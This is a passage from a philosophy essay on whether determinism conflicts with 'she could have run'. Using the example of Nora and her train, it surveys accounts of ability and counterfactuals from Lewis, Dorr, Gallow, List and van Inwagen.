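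An obvious remedy is to add that she could have tried. But if this means that she would have tried if she had tried to try, we can ask whether she could have tried to try, and a regress begins. Schlosser notes both the regress and the apparent absurdity of trying to try. In 1967 Chisholm added a different condition, that nothing before the event was a sufficient cause of her not trying. This blocks the counterexample, but if determinism is true, there is a sufficient cause whenever anybody doesn't try. With this condition, the analysis no longer lets determinists say that she could have done otherwise, which is what had made it attractive to them.

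Schlosser stops the regress by treating choice separately. Nora could have acted otherwise because her action depends on her intention, and she could have chosen otherwise because her intention depends on her reasons. If she had remembered an appointment, she would have decided to run. He assumes that she has the general abilities to run and to form the intention to run. Both sides of the free will debate accept that these abilities are compatible with determinism. A person who cannot form the intention lacks one of them, so the terrified Nora is no longer a counterexample. But because the account assumes general abilities, it cannot also explain what they are.

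### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara offer an explanation of that kind. In the version that Kearl and Wallace discuss, Nora is able to run in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to run when she tries to in those circumstances. A disposition and the matching conditional usually go together, but one can hold without the other. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if somebody dropped it. Similarly, a golfer can be disposed to hole short putts and still miss one.

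Randolph Clarke (2009) objected that this is not the ability that matters for freedom. In Schlosser's example, a sugar cube has the disposition to dissolve in water, but it isn't up to the cube whether to exercise it. A disposition is a general feature of a person, but when people ask whether Nora could have run for that train, they want to know what was in her control that morning.

Defenders can reply that sugar cubes don't choose, and that an action is up to a person when it comes from her choices in the right way. I doubt that Clarke's opponents can stop there, because the terrified Nora may well keep her disposition to run when she tries, and whether she can try is still open. Vetter and Jaster likewise find in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that the dispositional view shares some of the conditional analysis's problems and has others of its own.

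Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, include more of the agent's psychology in their account. They define her ability in terms of an intrinsic property that she keeps for long enough to act and that, together with suitable conditions, including her desires, would produce the action. The action must also cohere with what they call her personality frame. This requirement may exclude worlds in which Nora runs only because a different personality has replaced her own. Its implications are less clear for the Nora of the previous section, who never hurries unless she sees the doors closing, because running for open doors would have been out of character for her but still within her ability.

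### What the speaker holds fixed

Another tradition explains "can" without any "if". In a 1976 paper on time travel, Lewis proposed that something can happen when it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. An ape cannot speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's own do not, so in that sense he can speak it. But nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has never learned the language and in that sense he can't. Angelika Kratzer developed a general theory of "can" and "must" along these lines from 1977 onwards. If F stands for the facts held fixed:

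**Nora could have run if and only if there is a world where F holds and she runs.**

If F includes only her legs, the stairs and the doors, both the healthy Nora and the terrified Nora could have run. If we add their states of mind, including the terror, only the healthy Nora could have. If we add the entire past and the laws, then under determinism neither could have. Incompatibilists think that questions about freedom require F to include the entire past and the laws, and their main argument for this is the consequence argument.

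This explains how "she could have run" and "she could not have run" can both be true, much as the two colleagues who disagreed about the suitcase could both be right because they held different things fixed. But being able to do something takes more than its being possible. Nora can toss a coin, and the coin can land heads, but she isn't able to toss heads. Anthony Kenny raised a logical form of this objection in the 1970s. If there is a world where the coin lands heads or tails, there must be a world where it lands heads or a world where it lands tails. So if "can" means that there is such a world, anyone who can make the coin land heads-or-tails can make it land heads or can make it land tails. But Nora can make it land heads-or-tails without being able to do either of these.

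Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan (2017) therefore combine possibility with a conditional. In Kearl and Wallace's summary, an agent can do something if and only if there is some practically available option A such that, in the closest world where she tries to do A, she does that thing. The possibility concerns which things she might try, and the conditional concerns what would happen if she tried them. Whichever way Nora might toss the coin, it is not settled that it would land heads, so she is not clearly able to toss heads.

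The same theory covers "cannot but". Nora could not but miss the train if, for *every* available option, she misses it in the closest world where she tries that option. This claim is stronger than the even-if sentence, which is only about running. She might have caught the train by shouting to the guard, even if running would have failed.

Mandelkern and his colleagues tentatively suggest that a practically available option is one the agent could reasonably decide in favour of. This seems to give the right result for Mary, whose phobia prevents her from deciding to take a sweet. But Kearl and Wallace describe Mari, whose well-meaning therapist has misled her into thinking that she has no phobia. She can reasonably decide to take a red sweet, but she still can't try to take one. If availability depends on what she knows, the theory wrongly implies that she can.

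We could instead let it depend on all the facts, including the phobia that Mari doesn't know about. Lewis did something similar in notes published after his death, where he held that a person is able to do something if some basic action of hers would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. A basic action is one that she can perform without doing anything else first, such as raising an arm. An obstacle is something that would still prevent the action if things were slightly different. The phobia is an obstacle, but a passing reluctance to hurry presumably isn't, because she wouldn't have felt it if her morning had gone slightly differently.

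Kearl and Wallace think these theories may sort the cases correctly but take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, which is part of what the theories were supposed to explain. They regard this as a fault in a theory meant to reduce ability to something else, but not in one meant only to identify which sentences with "can" are true. I think it matters less to whether determinism conflicts with "she could have run", because a non-reductive account can still show that the two are consistent, provided that the ability it starts from does not itself require indeterminism.

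### Two physical states, one hesitation

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that compatibilists water down free will when they take "she could have" to mean that she would have succeeded if she had tried. He holds that people sometimes have more than one course of action really open to them, even if physics is deterministic, because a description of people as agents leaves out most of the physical detail.

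Suppose Nora's hesitation on the stairs could take either of two physical forms, p₁ and p₂, which differ in the positions of a few particles in her brain.

| Physical state at 8:00 | State of the agent at 8:00 | What the laws bring about by 8:01 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Nora hesitates | She stays |
| p₂ | Nora hesitates | She runs |

1. Each physical state has exactly one successor, so the physical level is deterministic.
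2. Both physical states realise the same state of the agent. No psychological description distinguishes them.
3. That state of the agent has two possible successors, staying and running.
4. So the level of agents is indeterministic, even though everything at that level depends on the physical level.

List's own diagram has six moments and up to three physical states for each higher-level state, but it works in the same way. He also argues that we should take the higher level seriously, because the best explanations in psychology and economics represent people as choosing between several options. In his view, scientists may regard as real whatever their best explanations require. Unemployment, for example, doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, but we still regard it as real.

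Critics most often object that the fork reflects only our ignorance. They say Nora was in fact in state p₁, from which she was bound to stay, and if we had known that, we would have seen no fork. List replies that he has already granted that the physical level is deterministic. Indeterminism among agents, he says, concerns what follows from the agent's state. He and Marcus Pivato have also shown that there could be an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, with no bottom level to settle the matter.

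That reply shows that the model is coherent, but I don't think it answers anyone who wants to know whether *Nora* had a choice, because it gives her no say in whether she was in p₁ or p₂. In terms of the possibility account, List holds the agent's state fixed and lets the physical details vary, while his critic holds the physical details fixed too. List's strongest reason for choosing his F is that we never mention p₁ when we explain what people do. His choice also gives a welcome result for the phobia. Terror is a psychological state, so it is part of the description of the agent, and if no physical form of that terror leads to running, the terrified Nora has no fork.

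Others object that branching makes actions random. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes when we describe it coarsely, but it doesn't have free will. List agrees about the coin, and also requires that the agent have goals and that her intentions cause what she does. He distinguishes the indeterminism of chance from the indeterminism of having several options. Gideon Rosen has asked whether the options in theories of choice need to be real, or whether the agent need only imagine she has them. List answers that economists already distinguish the options a person has from the smaller set she considers, which would make little sense if all of them were imaginary.

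### Choices in branching time

Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") includes branching possibilities in its definition of acting. *Facing the Future* (2001), by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, sets out the theory. Several histories, or complete courses of events, pass through a single moment and branch apart afterwards. The choices open to an agent at that moment divide the histories into groups, and by acting she selects a group but not a particular history within it. In deliberative stit, a version of the theory, she sees to it that something is the case if it holds in every history in the group she selects and fails in at least one other history through that moment.

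Suppose Nora can choose between two groups of histories, *stay* and *run*. She misses the train in every history in *stay*. In *run*, she catches it if the guard holds the doors and misses it otherwise. If she stays, she sees to it that she misses the train. She could have refrained from seeing to this by running, since running doesn't guarantee that she misses it. But she could not have seen to it that she *caught* the train, because that depended on the guard. The phrase "could have done otherwise" doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

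The theory requires more than one history through each moment, because nobody sees to anything if only one is ever possible. Belnap and his co-authors have genuinely open futures in mind, but someone who accepts List's argument could try using agent-level histories instead.

### "Could", "would" and "might"

We can now compare the determinist claim with "she could have run". Let P state the actual past and laws. Determinism implies that Nora stays in every world where P holds. Here are two worlds that make this consistent with the conditional analysis:

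- In the actual world, P holds, and Nora neither tries to run nor runs.
- In the closest world where she tries to run, P is false and she runs.

The first makes "given the past and the laws, she would not have run" true. For a healthy Nora, the second makes T > R true, and therefore "she could have run". P may be false in that second world because of a small miracle or because the past was different. On the possibility account, the same world is enough for "she could have run" as long as F does not include all of P. Someone who insists on including all of P will find a conflict, but needs a reason to include it.

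"Might" is different. Lewis's account of it, which we met when Nora might have tripped, rests on this definition:

**A might-counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent B is true if and only if A > ¬B is false.**

So "given the past and the laws, she might have run" is the negation of P > ¬R, which is the determinist claim put as a counterfactual. The two can't both be true, whichever worlds are closest. This argument doesn't apply to "could", because "she could have run" doesn't mean "it is false that she would not have run" on any of the accounts above.

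On Lewis's definition, the conflict arises even if determinism is false. In the actual world P is true and Nora stays, which is enough to make P > ¬R true. So if the laws had given her an even chance of running, it would still be false that, given the past and the laws, she might have run. That is hard to accept, and in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* Lewis allowed another reading of "might", on which "she might have run" means that there would have been some chance of her running. On that reading an indeterminist can say that she might have run, but a determinist still can't.

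In ordinary speech, "she might have run" often has a different antecedent or a different meaning. "She might have run if she had looked at the clock" is about worlds in which she looks at the clock, so it doesn't contradict any claim about worlds with exactly our past. "She might have run" can also mean that nobody could be sure beforehand that she wouldn't run, which is a claim about evidence. Moore counted this as a further sense of "could have", and Austin thought that using "could" for it might be a vulgarism.

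### When people say that an agent had to

On the accounts so far, whether Nora could have run depends on her abilities, her situation and perhaps her psychology. Experiments suggest that people's judgements also depend on how good the alternatives were. *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done* (Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips, 2021) describes a pair of cases from Phillips and Knobe (2009) in which a chief surgeon orders a junior doctor to prescribe a drug, and the doctor reluctantly obeys. When the drug will help the patient, participants typically say that the doctor was forced to prescribe it. When it will harm the patient, most say that he wasn't, although the order constrains him equally. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) similarly found that people agree more readily that an agent could have done something else when what he did was wrong.

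One explanation is that people want to blame the doctor and adjust their other judgements to fit. Another is that wrongdoing brings better alternatives to mind. Bernhard and colleagues tested this with a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Joe, a contestant on a television show, must survive for a month on a desert island. He opens a pack and has to leave one item behind. The pack contains a ring, an axe and, depending on the condition, either a stuffed animal or a fishing pole. He leaves the ring behind in both conditions.

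In one version of the experiment, each participant judged eight such choices, four in each condition, rating from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the contestant "had to" reject the item. In another, separate groups saw the two conditions and answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The draft, which had not been peer reviewed, reports that changing how sensible the alternatives were affected judgements of force much as changing their morality did. People were more inclined to say that Joe had to leave the ring when the only alternatives were to leave something useful.

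The conditional analysis does not predict this, because Joe would have left the axe behind if he had chosen to, whatever else was in the pack. The possibility account does better, because context may exclude worlds where people do silly or outrageous things. But "had to" can also mean "had to, if he wanted to survive", and participants who took it that way were judging what his goal required, without denying that he was able to reject the axe. The finding about "could" is harder to explain away this way. If it extends to Nora, people who know that a child was waiting at the other end will be more likely to say that she could have run than people who think she was only going shopping, even if both groups agree about her legs, the stairs and the doors.

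## Does determinism make it true that she would have failed even if she had tried?

Determinism by itself doesn't imply anything about what would have happened if Nora had run. Anyone who uses it to conclude that she would have failed anyway needs further premises about what would have stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes a common first reaction to determinism, that we have a fate we cannot avoid, whatever we choose and however hard we try. In Nora's case, that reaction amounts to the even-if sentence.

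### Holding the past and the laws fixed

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) states the premises that seem to be needed. Let H be a complete and true description of the world's history up to a million years ago, let L be the laws of nature, and suppose that determinism is true.

1. If Nora had run, H would still have been true.
2. If Nora had run, L would still have been true.
3. H and L together necessitate every truth, including the truth that Nora did not run. (This is determinism.)
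4. Whatever follows necessarily from things that would have been true if Nora had run would also have been true if she had run. (This is closure.)
5. So if Nora had run, she would not have run.

Dorr's example is a person who doesn't blink at a certain moment, and he concludes that if she had blinked, she would have failed to blink. Each premise seems plausible, since running up some stairs would surely not have changed what happened a million years ago or how gravity works.

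The argument proves more than line 5. By the same reasoning, *every* actual truth would still have been true if Nora had run, a result that Dorr calls Triviality. One of these truths is that she missed the train, so the even-if sentence follows. But if Nora had run, she would have run, and by line 5 she would also not have run. A contradiction necessitates everything, so by closure the if-sentence is true as well, and so is "If Nora had run, she would have turned into a butterfly". Both the if-sentence and the even-if sentence are then vacuously true, and neither gives any information about the doors or the stairs. The argument does not favor the view that running was hopeless, since it also proves the opposite.

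Dorr restricts the argument to the ordinary reading of counterfactuals, on which Smith would have died if he had jumped from the roof. It sounds obvious that if Nora had run, the past would have to have been different, and equally obvious that a miracle would have to have occurred. Dorr suspects that "would have to" prompts a special reading, as it does when Beth talks about the safety net, so we can't use either claim to decide which premise to reject on the ordinary reading.

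### Accepting the conclusion

One response is to accept that if determinism is true, all counterfactuals about what Nora didn't do are trivially true. Dorr thinks this response is radical but not crazy. Many incompatibilists believe that everybody, including people who say they are determinists, assumes deep down that determinism is false, and such an assumption might affect what "if" means. Some theories of branching time treat counterfactuals as material conditionals wherever histories do not branch.

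But we also use counterfactuals about things that make no choices. Given a detailed description of a row of dominoes, people can work out which would fall if the first fell, and they do this in much the same way whether or not the dominoes obey deterministic laws. Dorr finds it implausible that this skill leads to constant error in the deterministic case. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adds that many good scientific explanations rely on counterfactuals. Even if nobody in a deterministic world acted freely, we would still want to explain why a train left late, which requires knowing what would have happened if the doors had closed earlier.

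One could defend the conclusion more technically by arguing that determinism, as Dorr defines it, could not be true. Laws do not name individuals, so perhaps they can never determine which particle plays which role. Dorr answers that we can repeat the argument with a weaker determinism, limited to facts that don't concern particular individuals. In a world that is deterministic in this weaker sense and where nobody ever runs for a train, the argument would imply that if Nora had run for hers, nobody would ever have run for a train, which is surely false.

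### Denying closure

Line 4 has exceptions if we state it without restrictions. Suppose nobody could possibly be a poached egg. Then "Nora is a poached egg" necessitates everything, including that she is a normal human being. But it seems wrong to say that she would have been a normal human being if she had been a poached egg.

Other exceptions need infinitely many premises. Suppose that history has a beginning but no end. On Lewis's theory, if history had not gone exactly as it did, its first second would still have been the same, and so would its first two seconds, and so on for any number of seconds, because the divergence could always have come later. Together, these claims imply that all of history would have been the same, which contradicts the supposition that it went differently.

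Neither kind of exception applies here, because running was possible and the argument combines only two premises, one about the past and one about the laws. Closure restricted to such cases is very hard to give up. We rely on it when we reason that if Nora had run, she would have reached the doors in ten seconds and they would still have been open, so she would have caught the train. Dorr therefore concludes that if she had run, either the laws or the distant past would have been different.

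### A small miracle

On Lewis's view, as Dorr presents it, our laws would not have held without exception if Nora had run. History would have been exactly the same until a few seconds before she ran. Then something that our laws rule out would have happened, probably in her brain. A few neurons that did not actually fire would have fired, and from then on everything would have followed our laws again, including her setting off up the stairs. The event is a "miracle" only in the sense that it breaks the laws of the actual world.

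The miracle is so late and so small that it leaves the stairs, the doors and Nora's legs as they actually were. If the doors actually stayed open, she reaches them and catches the train, so the if-sentence is true and the even-if sentence is false. If they actually locked early, a few extra neurons firing in her head would not have unlocked them, so the even-if sentence is true instead.

It may seem that Lewis has saved Nora's ability to run by giving her the power to break the laws of nature. In 1981 he replied that this description runs together two abilities:

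- **Strong ability:** she is able to do something that would itself break a law, or would cause an event that breaks one.
- **Weak ability:** she is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken.

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagines a physicist who can build an accelerator that drives protons to twice the speed of light. If the laws rule out that speed, the physicist has the strong ability, which no sensible determinist would attribute to anyone. Nora doesn't need the strong ability to run upstairs, because running upstairs breaks no law and would not have caused the miracle, which would already have happened. She has only the weak ability. Whether that claim is less incredible depends on how bad it is to say that the laws would have been broken at all, and Dorr thinks it is worse than Lewis realised.

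He asks us to imagine Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, which is true. Frank is debating Nancy, who believes that L has a few isolated exceptions. Lewis's view implies that if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Nancy would have been right and Frank would have spent his career defending a false claim. It implies the same about what would have been the case if Nora had run for her train.

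Lewis's view would also give Frank what Dorr calls "a sovereign remedy against regret". After doing something foolish, he could always console himself that if he hadn't done it, his life's work would have been mistaken. But whether Nora's regret about standing still is reasonable should not depend on how much she cares about physics.

### A slightly different past

Dorr holds the laws fixed but not the exact past. If Nora had run, H would have been false, because the world would have been different all the way back to its beginning. This sounds much worse than a few stray neurons, but Dorr argues that the differences would have been microscopic until shortly before she ran.

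We rely on facts about the past when we use counterfactuals. Someone who says, "If Nora had run, it would have been the first time in months", assumes that she would still have spent those months not running. Dorr agrees that a theory must preserve most reasoning of this kind. But an approximately identical past is enough to preserve it, since the position of one particle a million years ago does not usually affect what we say about trains.

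Lewis doubted that such a past is possible under determinism. In worlds like ours, small differences soon grow into large ones. So a world with our laws in which Nora runs at 8:00 might have to differ visibly from ours centuries earlier.

Dorr's reply starts from the fact that, in the best deterministic theories of physics, the state of the world depends continuously on its initial state. Let φ(x, p) be the state that the laws produce x seconds after an initial state p, and let d measure how much two states differ. Then for any stretch of time t and any tolerance ε, however small, there is a region around p such that every initial state p′ in that region satisfies

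**d(φ(x, p′), φ(x, p)) < ε for every x from 0 to t.**

If the past is finite, we can therefore find worlds that obey our laws and stay as similar to ours as we like until 7:59, by choosing an initial state close enough to the actual one.

Dorr still has to show that Nora runs in at least one of these worlds, and for this he uses the growth of small differences that had worried Lewis. Worlds that are almost indistinguishable at 7:59 can be very different a minute later, so we should expect them to continue in a wide variety of ways. On a roulette wheel, tiny differences in the spin decide where the ball stops, and Dorr thinks we have strong reason to believe that every number comes up in some lawful world that was almost exactly like ours until the spin. Scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as a chance process too. He infers that any medically possible pattern of firing occurs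 within the next few seconds in some such world, and so that Nora starts to run in at least one of them.

The inference relies on an unproved conjecture in statistical mechanics. Roughly, the conjecture is that once we know the world's present large-scale state, knowing its large-scale past barely helps us predict its large-scale future. Dorr doesn't expect a proof soon, even for a toy system, but he points out that physicists use the conjecture to derive equations that have turned out to be extremely accurate. He also needs much less than the conjecture implies, since a single suitable world is enough.

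That seems reasonable for someone starting to run, but not for every antecedent. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have been on a different course for weeks or years beforehand, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr suggests that we can still hold the approximate history of the Earth fixed, but we must then suppose that a series of unlikely events kept the astronomers from noticing.

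On this view, as on Lewis's, which of Nora's two sentences is true depends on the doors. Dorr supposes that some particles would have been in undetectably different positions in the past, but that the doors would have been as they were. Nora's friend, by contrast, supposed that the doors would already have been closing.

Even undetectable changes raise a worry about causation. On Dorr's view, the early universe would have been different if Nora had run, so it may seem that she caused it to be as it was by standing still. Dorr denies that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation. Lewis can hardly press this objection, since on his own theory the last few seconds before she ran would have been different too. We could avoid any such dependence only by supposing that the miracle happens at the moment she runs. Nora would then go from standing still to full stride in an instant, which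 might startle her so much that she would not catch anything.

A defender of Lewis could look for a counterpart to Frank, someone whose career depends on the exact past as Frank's depends on the laws. That person would have to defend some truth about the early universe that, together with L, implies that there is no glass of water on her lectern. Any such truth, stated in physical terms, would involve so many particles and decimal places that nobody could formulate it. Dorr's closest substitute is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the early universe, whatever its details, was in a state that, together with L, implies that there is no glass on her lectern. If we had put a glass there, she would have been wrong. This is much less surprising than the result about Frank, because her claim was about that lectern all along.

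The contrast depends on the laws being simple and the initial state being complicated. Dorr accepts that if the laws were complicated and the initial state simple, we should hold the initial state fixed instead. He also accepts that in a universe that began as its own mirror image and has laws that preserve the symmetry, if Nora had run, her mirror twin would have run too, although neither can affect the other. That is hard to believe, but such a universe is exotic, whereas Frank's talk is an ordinary case.

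### Keeping both the laws and the initial conditions

Gallow thinks we don't have to choose. He is interested in causal counterfactuals, where we hold fixed everything that the antecedent doesn't causally influence. He accepts both "If Nora had run, no law of nature would have been violated" and "If Nora had run, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same" on this reading. He also denies Triviality, so he has to reject closure.

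His theory evaluates counterfactuals with causal models. A model consists of variables and equations that specify how some variables influence others. A simple model of Nora's morning might contain the following:

- R = 0 (Nora does not run; R = 1 would mean that she does)
- D = 1 (the doors stay open; D = 0 would mean that they lock early)
- C := R × D (she catches the train, C = 1, only if she runs and the doors stay open)

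To find out whether she would have caught the train if she had run, we set R to 1, leave D as it is, and calculate C. C is 1, so the if-sentence is true. If D were 0 instead, C would be 0, and the even-if sentence would be true. In general, a counterfactual is true if, in some correct model, setting the variables to make its antecedent true also makes its consequent true.

We can build another model with a variable V for whether any law is violated. Nora's running doesn't influence V, so when we change R, V keeps its actual value and no law is violated. A third model has a variable I for the initial conditions, which also stay the same.

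Gallow argues that Nora's running has no influence on V. On his account, it influences V only if the value of V depends in a regular way on what she does throughout the worlds that are not too different from ours. If those worlds diverge from ours by miracles, they include some where a miracle makes Nora stand still in a slightly different way, as well as our own, where she stands still without one. So whether she runs does not determine whether a miracle occurs. If the worlds instead differ from ours in their pasts, no miracle occurs in any of them, whether she runs or not. In both cases, her running has no influence on V, and a parallel argument covers I. However, the argument requires that other worlds where Nora stands still count as near, which Lewis and Stalnaker would not allow when she actually stands still.

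The contradiction would return if we could put R, V and I into one model. Gallow rules this out because a correct model may contain only variables whose values can occur in every combination. Under determinism, Nora can't run in a world with the same initial conditions and no violation of the laws. The two counterfactuals therefore come from different models, and we can't combine them in any correct model. Closure still holds within any one model, so we can still infer from the open doors and Nora's speed that she would catch the train.

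A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it doesn't settle whether, if Nora had run, either the initial conditions would have been different or a law would have been violated. If determinism is true, her running necessitates that one of these was the case, so the counterfactual seems to follow. But evaluating it would require the forbidden model, so the theory doesn't classify it as true or as false. Gallow admits that a similar sentence seems undeniable as ordinary English, and replies that it isn't a causal counterfactual. If he had to extend the theory, he would probably call such cases indeterminate.

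Gallow is willing to accept this consequence partly because bets on the past or on the laws cause trouble in decision theory for both Lewis and Dorr. But Lewis and Dorr can each describe a complete world in which Nora runs, while Gallow's theory offers only partial descriptions that we are not allowed to combine.

The table shows what each view implies if the doors actually stayed open.

| If Nora had run ... | Accepting Triviality | Lewis | Dorr | Gallow |
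|---|---|---|---|---|
| the laws would have held | True | False | True | True |
| the initial conditions would have been exactly the same | True | True | False | True |
| at least one of these would have been different | True | True | True | No verdict |
| she would have caught the train | True | True | True | True |
| she would not have caught the train | True | False | False | False |

Lewis, Dorr and Gallow disagree about the early universe and Nora's neurons but agree about the train. If the doors had locked early, all three would reverse their last two answers. Determinism by itself therefore gives no reason to prefer the even-if sentence.

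### The consequence argument

Determinism might still imply that Nora could not have run. Van Inwagen argues for this kind of conclusion with the example of a judge who would have spared a criminal if he had raised his hand. The judge deliberates calmly, under no pressure, and does not raise it. Van Inwagen introduces the phrase "could have rendered a proposition false" to state the argument. For example, if Nora could have run, then she could have rendered false the proposition that she stood still.

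We can replace the judge with Nora. Let H again describe the world long before she was born, let L be the laws, and let S describe the complete state of the world at 8:00, when she stood still.

1. If determinism is true, H and L together entail S.
2. If Nora had run at 8:00, S would have been false.
3. If step 2 is true and Nora could have run, then she could have rendered S false.
4. If she could have rendered S false, and H and L together entail S, then she could have rendered the conjunction of H and L false.
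5. If she could have rendered that conjunction false, then she could have rendered L false.
6. She could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, Nora could not have run.

Van Inwagen supports step 5 with a general principle about truths that concern only the time before a person's birth. The principle applies, for example, to the conjunction "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". If he can render it false, he can do so only by visiting Alaska, because nothing he does will affect the Armada.

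Van Inwagen supports step 6 with the example of the physicist and the accelerator. Suppose that nothing travels faster than light, but only because nobody carries out the experiment, which is too expensive. If the physicist *could* carry it out, then "Nothing travels faster than light" is true but is not a law. Van Inwagen thinks it is part of the concept of a law that nobody can render it false.

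This argument is also meant to count against the conditional analysis of ability. If we replace step 6 with "It is not the case that if Nora had chosen to render L false, she would have done so", the result still seems true. If the conditional analysis made one of the steps false, van Inwagen would count this as evidence against the analysis, since he has argued for each step separately. To resist the argument, a compatibilist must therefore find a mistake in his defense of those steps.

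Even if all seven steps are correct, the even-if sentence doesn't follow. The conclusion that Nora could not have run leaves open what would have happened if she had. An incompatibilist can say, "She could not have run, but if she had, she would have caught the train." We may say the same of someone whose terror of stairs prevents her from trying. Step 2 is itself a counterfactual about Nora's running, and it is informative only if such counterfactuals are not all trivially true.

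Lewis replies to the argument with his distinction between two abilities. On the strong reading, Nora could have rendered a proposition false if she could have done something that would have been, or caused, an event inconsistent with it. Step 5 fails because her running would have been inconsistent with H and L together but not with L alone, since she runs in some worlds where L holds and the past is different.

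On the weak reading, she could have rendered a proposition false if she could have done something such that, if she had done it, the proposition would have been false. Lewis rejects step 6 on this reading, because L would have been false if she had run. Someone who shares Dorr's view of counterfactuals can accept step 6 and reject step 5, since the conjunction would have been false because H would have been false.

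### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1983 van Inwagen published a version of the argument that relies on a rule he called Beta. Suppose nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether q is true if p is. Beta lets us infer that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether q is true. Since nobody seems to have a choice about the distant past, about the laws, or about which truths they jointly entail, applying Beta twice gives the conclusion that nobody has a choice about anything.

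Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta fails. Suppose Nora had a coin in her pocket that she could have tossed but didn't. She had no choice about the coin not landing heads, because she couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. Together with the uncontroversial assumption that nobody has a choice about necessary truths, Beta implies that she had no choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it.

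One way to avoid the problem is to treat the past and the laws as a single proposition and to assume that nobody could have rendered it false. Beta is then unnecessary, because the argument needs only a weaker rule about what that proposition necessitates. Alexander Pruss (2013) showed that standard theories of counterfactuals make this rule valid if we understand "could have rendered false" in Lewis's weak sense. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, argues that this sense leads to trouble with the coin. His proof, with Nora as the person who could have tossed it, goes as follows:

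1. If Nora had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails.
2. It is false that if she had tossed it, it would have landed heads.
3. It is false that if she had tossed it, it would have landed tails.
4. If she had tossed it, the claims in steps 2 and 3 would still have been true, because tossing a coin gives nobody control over how it lands.
5. In a world where she tosses the coin, the closest world in which she tosses it is that world itself. So if the claim in step 2 is true there, the coin does not land heads there.
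6. From steps 4 and 5, if she had tossed the coin, it would not have landed heads. By step 1, it would therefore have landed tails, which contradicts step 3.

Step 5 relies on the principle that every world is closer to itself than any other world is, which Lewis and Stalnaker both accept. Waldrop concludes that we must give up either this principle or the weak reading as an account of what people can render false. Lewis has a way out, since he regarded "could have rendered false" as a technical term whose ordinary meaning didn't matter. With a stipulated meaning, he can simply reject step 4. Waldrop sets this use of the phrase aside, and his proof is aimed at philosophers who offer the weak reading as an analysis of something we already understand. (Stalnaker's theory blocks the proof earlier, because it doesn't allow steps 2 and 3 both to be true.)

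Van Inwagen later repaired Beta by changing "would" to "might". He calls a truth untouchable if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. Nora's coin is then no longer a counterexample. If she had tossed it, it might have landed heads, so the truth that it didn't land heads is not untouchable.

Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proves that the repaired rule is valid. On Lewis's definition of "might", a truth is untouchable if and only if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done that they were able to do. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" are both untouchable. Then both would still have been true whatever anyone had done that they were able to do, and q would have been true as well, so q is also untouchable.

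1. If she did it, p would still be true.
2. If she did it, "if p, then q" would still be true.
3. So if she did it, q would still be true. (This is a form of closure.)
4. The person and the act were arbitrary, and q is actually true, so q is untouchable.

Hausmann needs closure only for possible antecedents, because nobody is able to do the impossible. He admits that the new definition has strange results. For example, anyone who does something he is able to do, such as shaving himself, counts as able to falsify the claim that two and two are five, because that claim is already false. But this doesn't undermine an argument that applies the definition only to truths.

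The argument needs true premises as well as a valid rule, and Hausmann leaves open whether they are true. The premises now require that H and L would both still have been true whatever Nora had done, among the things she was able to do. If she was able to run, Lewis will deny this about L, and Dorr will deny it about H. Gallow can accept that neither H nor L is under her control while leaving open whether their conjunction is.

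Dorr thinks that his triviality argument weakens the case for these premises. He knows of nobody, incompatibilists included, who accepts that a contradiction would have been true if anyone in a deterministic world had acted differently. So everyone must reject one of the assumptions that imply this. If they reject the assumption that the past would have been exactly the same if Nora had run, they can no longer defend the matching premise of the consequence argument just by calling it obvious, because both seemed obvious for the same reasons.

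This doesn't prove that Nora could have run. An incompatibilist may have an independent reason for thinking that people can do only what the actual past and laws allow. Van Inwagen's claim about the concept of a law is meant to provide one, and Dorr grants that such a reason might help those who agree with Lewis that a law would have been broken. He finds it much harder to imagine a comparable reason for those who share his own view that the past would have been different, since hardly anyone has an everyday notion of ability that depends on the exact positions of particles before there were people.

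## Can a contradiction derived from "she did not try" settle the question?

The past and the laws conflict with the supposition that Nora ran, and her own psychology can seem to conflict with the supposition that she didn't. People who know how badly she wanted to catch the train, and how sensible she usually is, may feel that she can't have just stood there, or that her standing there must be evidence about her chances. The argument below makes this feeling precise. It is a reconstruction and doesn't come from a published text, although decision theorists often make assumptions like its premises.

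1. Nora wanted to catch the train more than she wanted to avoid running.
2. She believed that she would catch it if she ran and miss it if she did not.
3. Nora always does what she believes will best get her what she wants.
4. Suppose that she did not run.
5. By steps 1 to 3, she ran.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition is false and she ran.

This argument is a reductio, which refutes an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it. Its steps are valid, but Nora did not run, so the conclusion is false and at least one of the first three premises must be false too. The supposition in step 4 is true, and it isn't needed to reach step 5, because the premises already imply that she ran. The contradiction is therefore between three claims about Nora's mind and the fact that she stood still, and none of those claims is about whether the doors were open.

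### What follows from denying each premise

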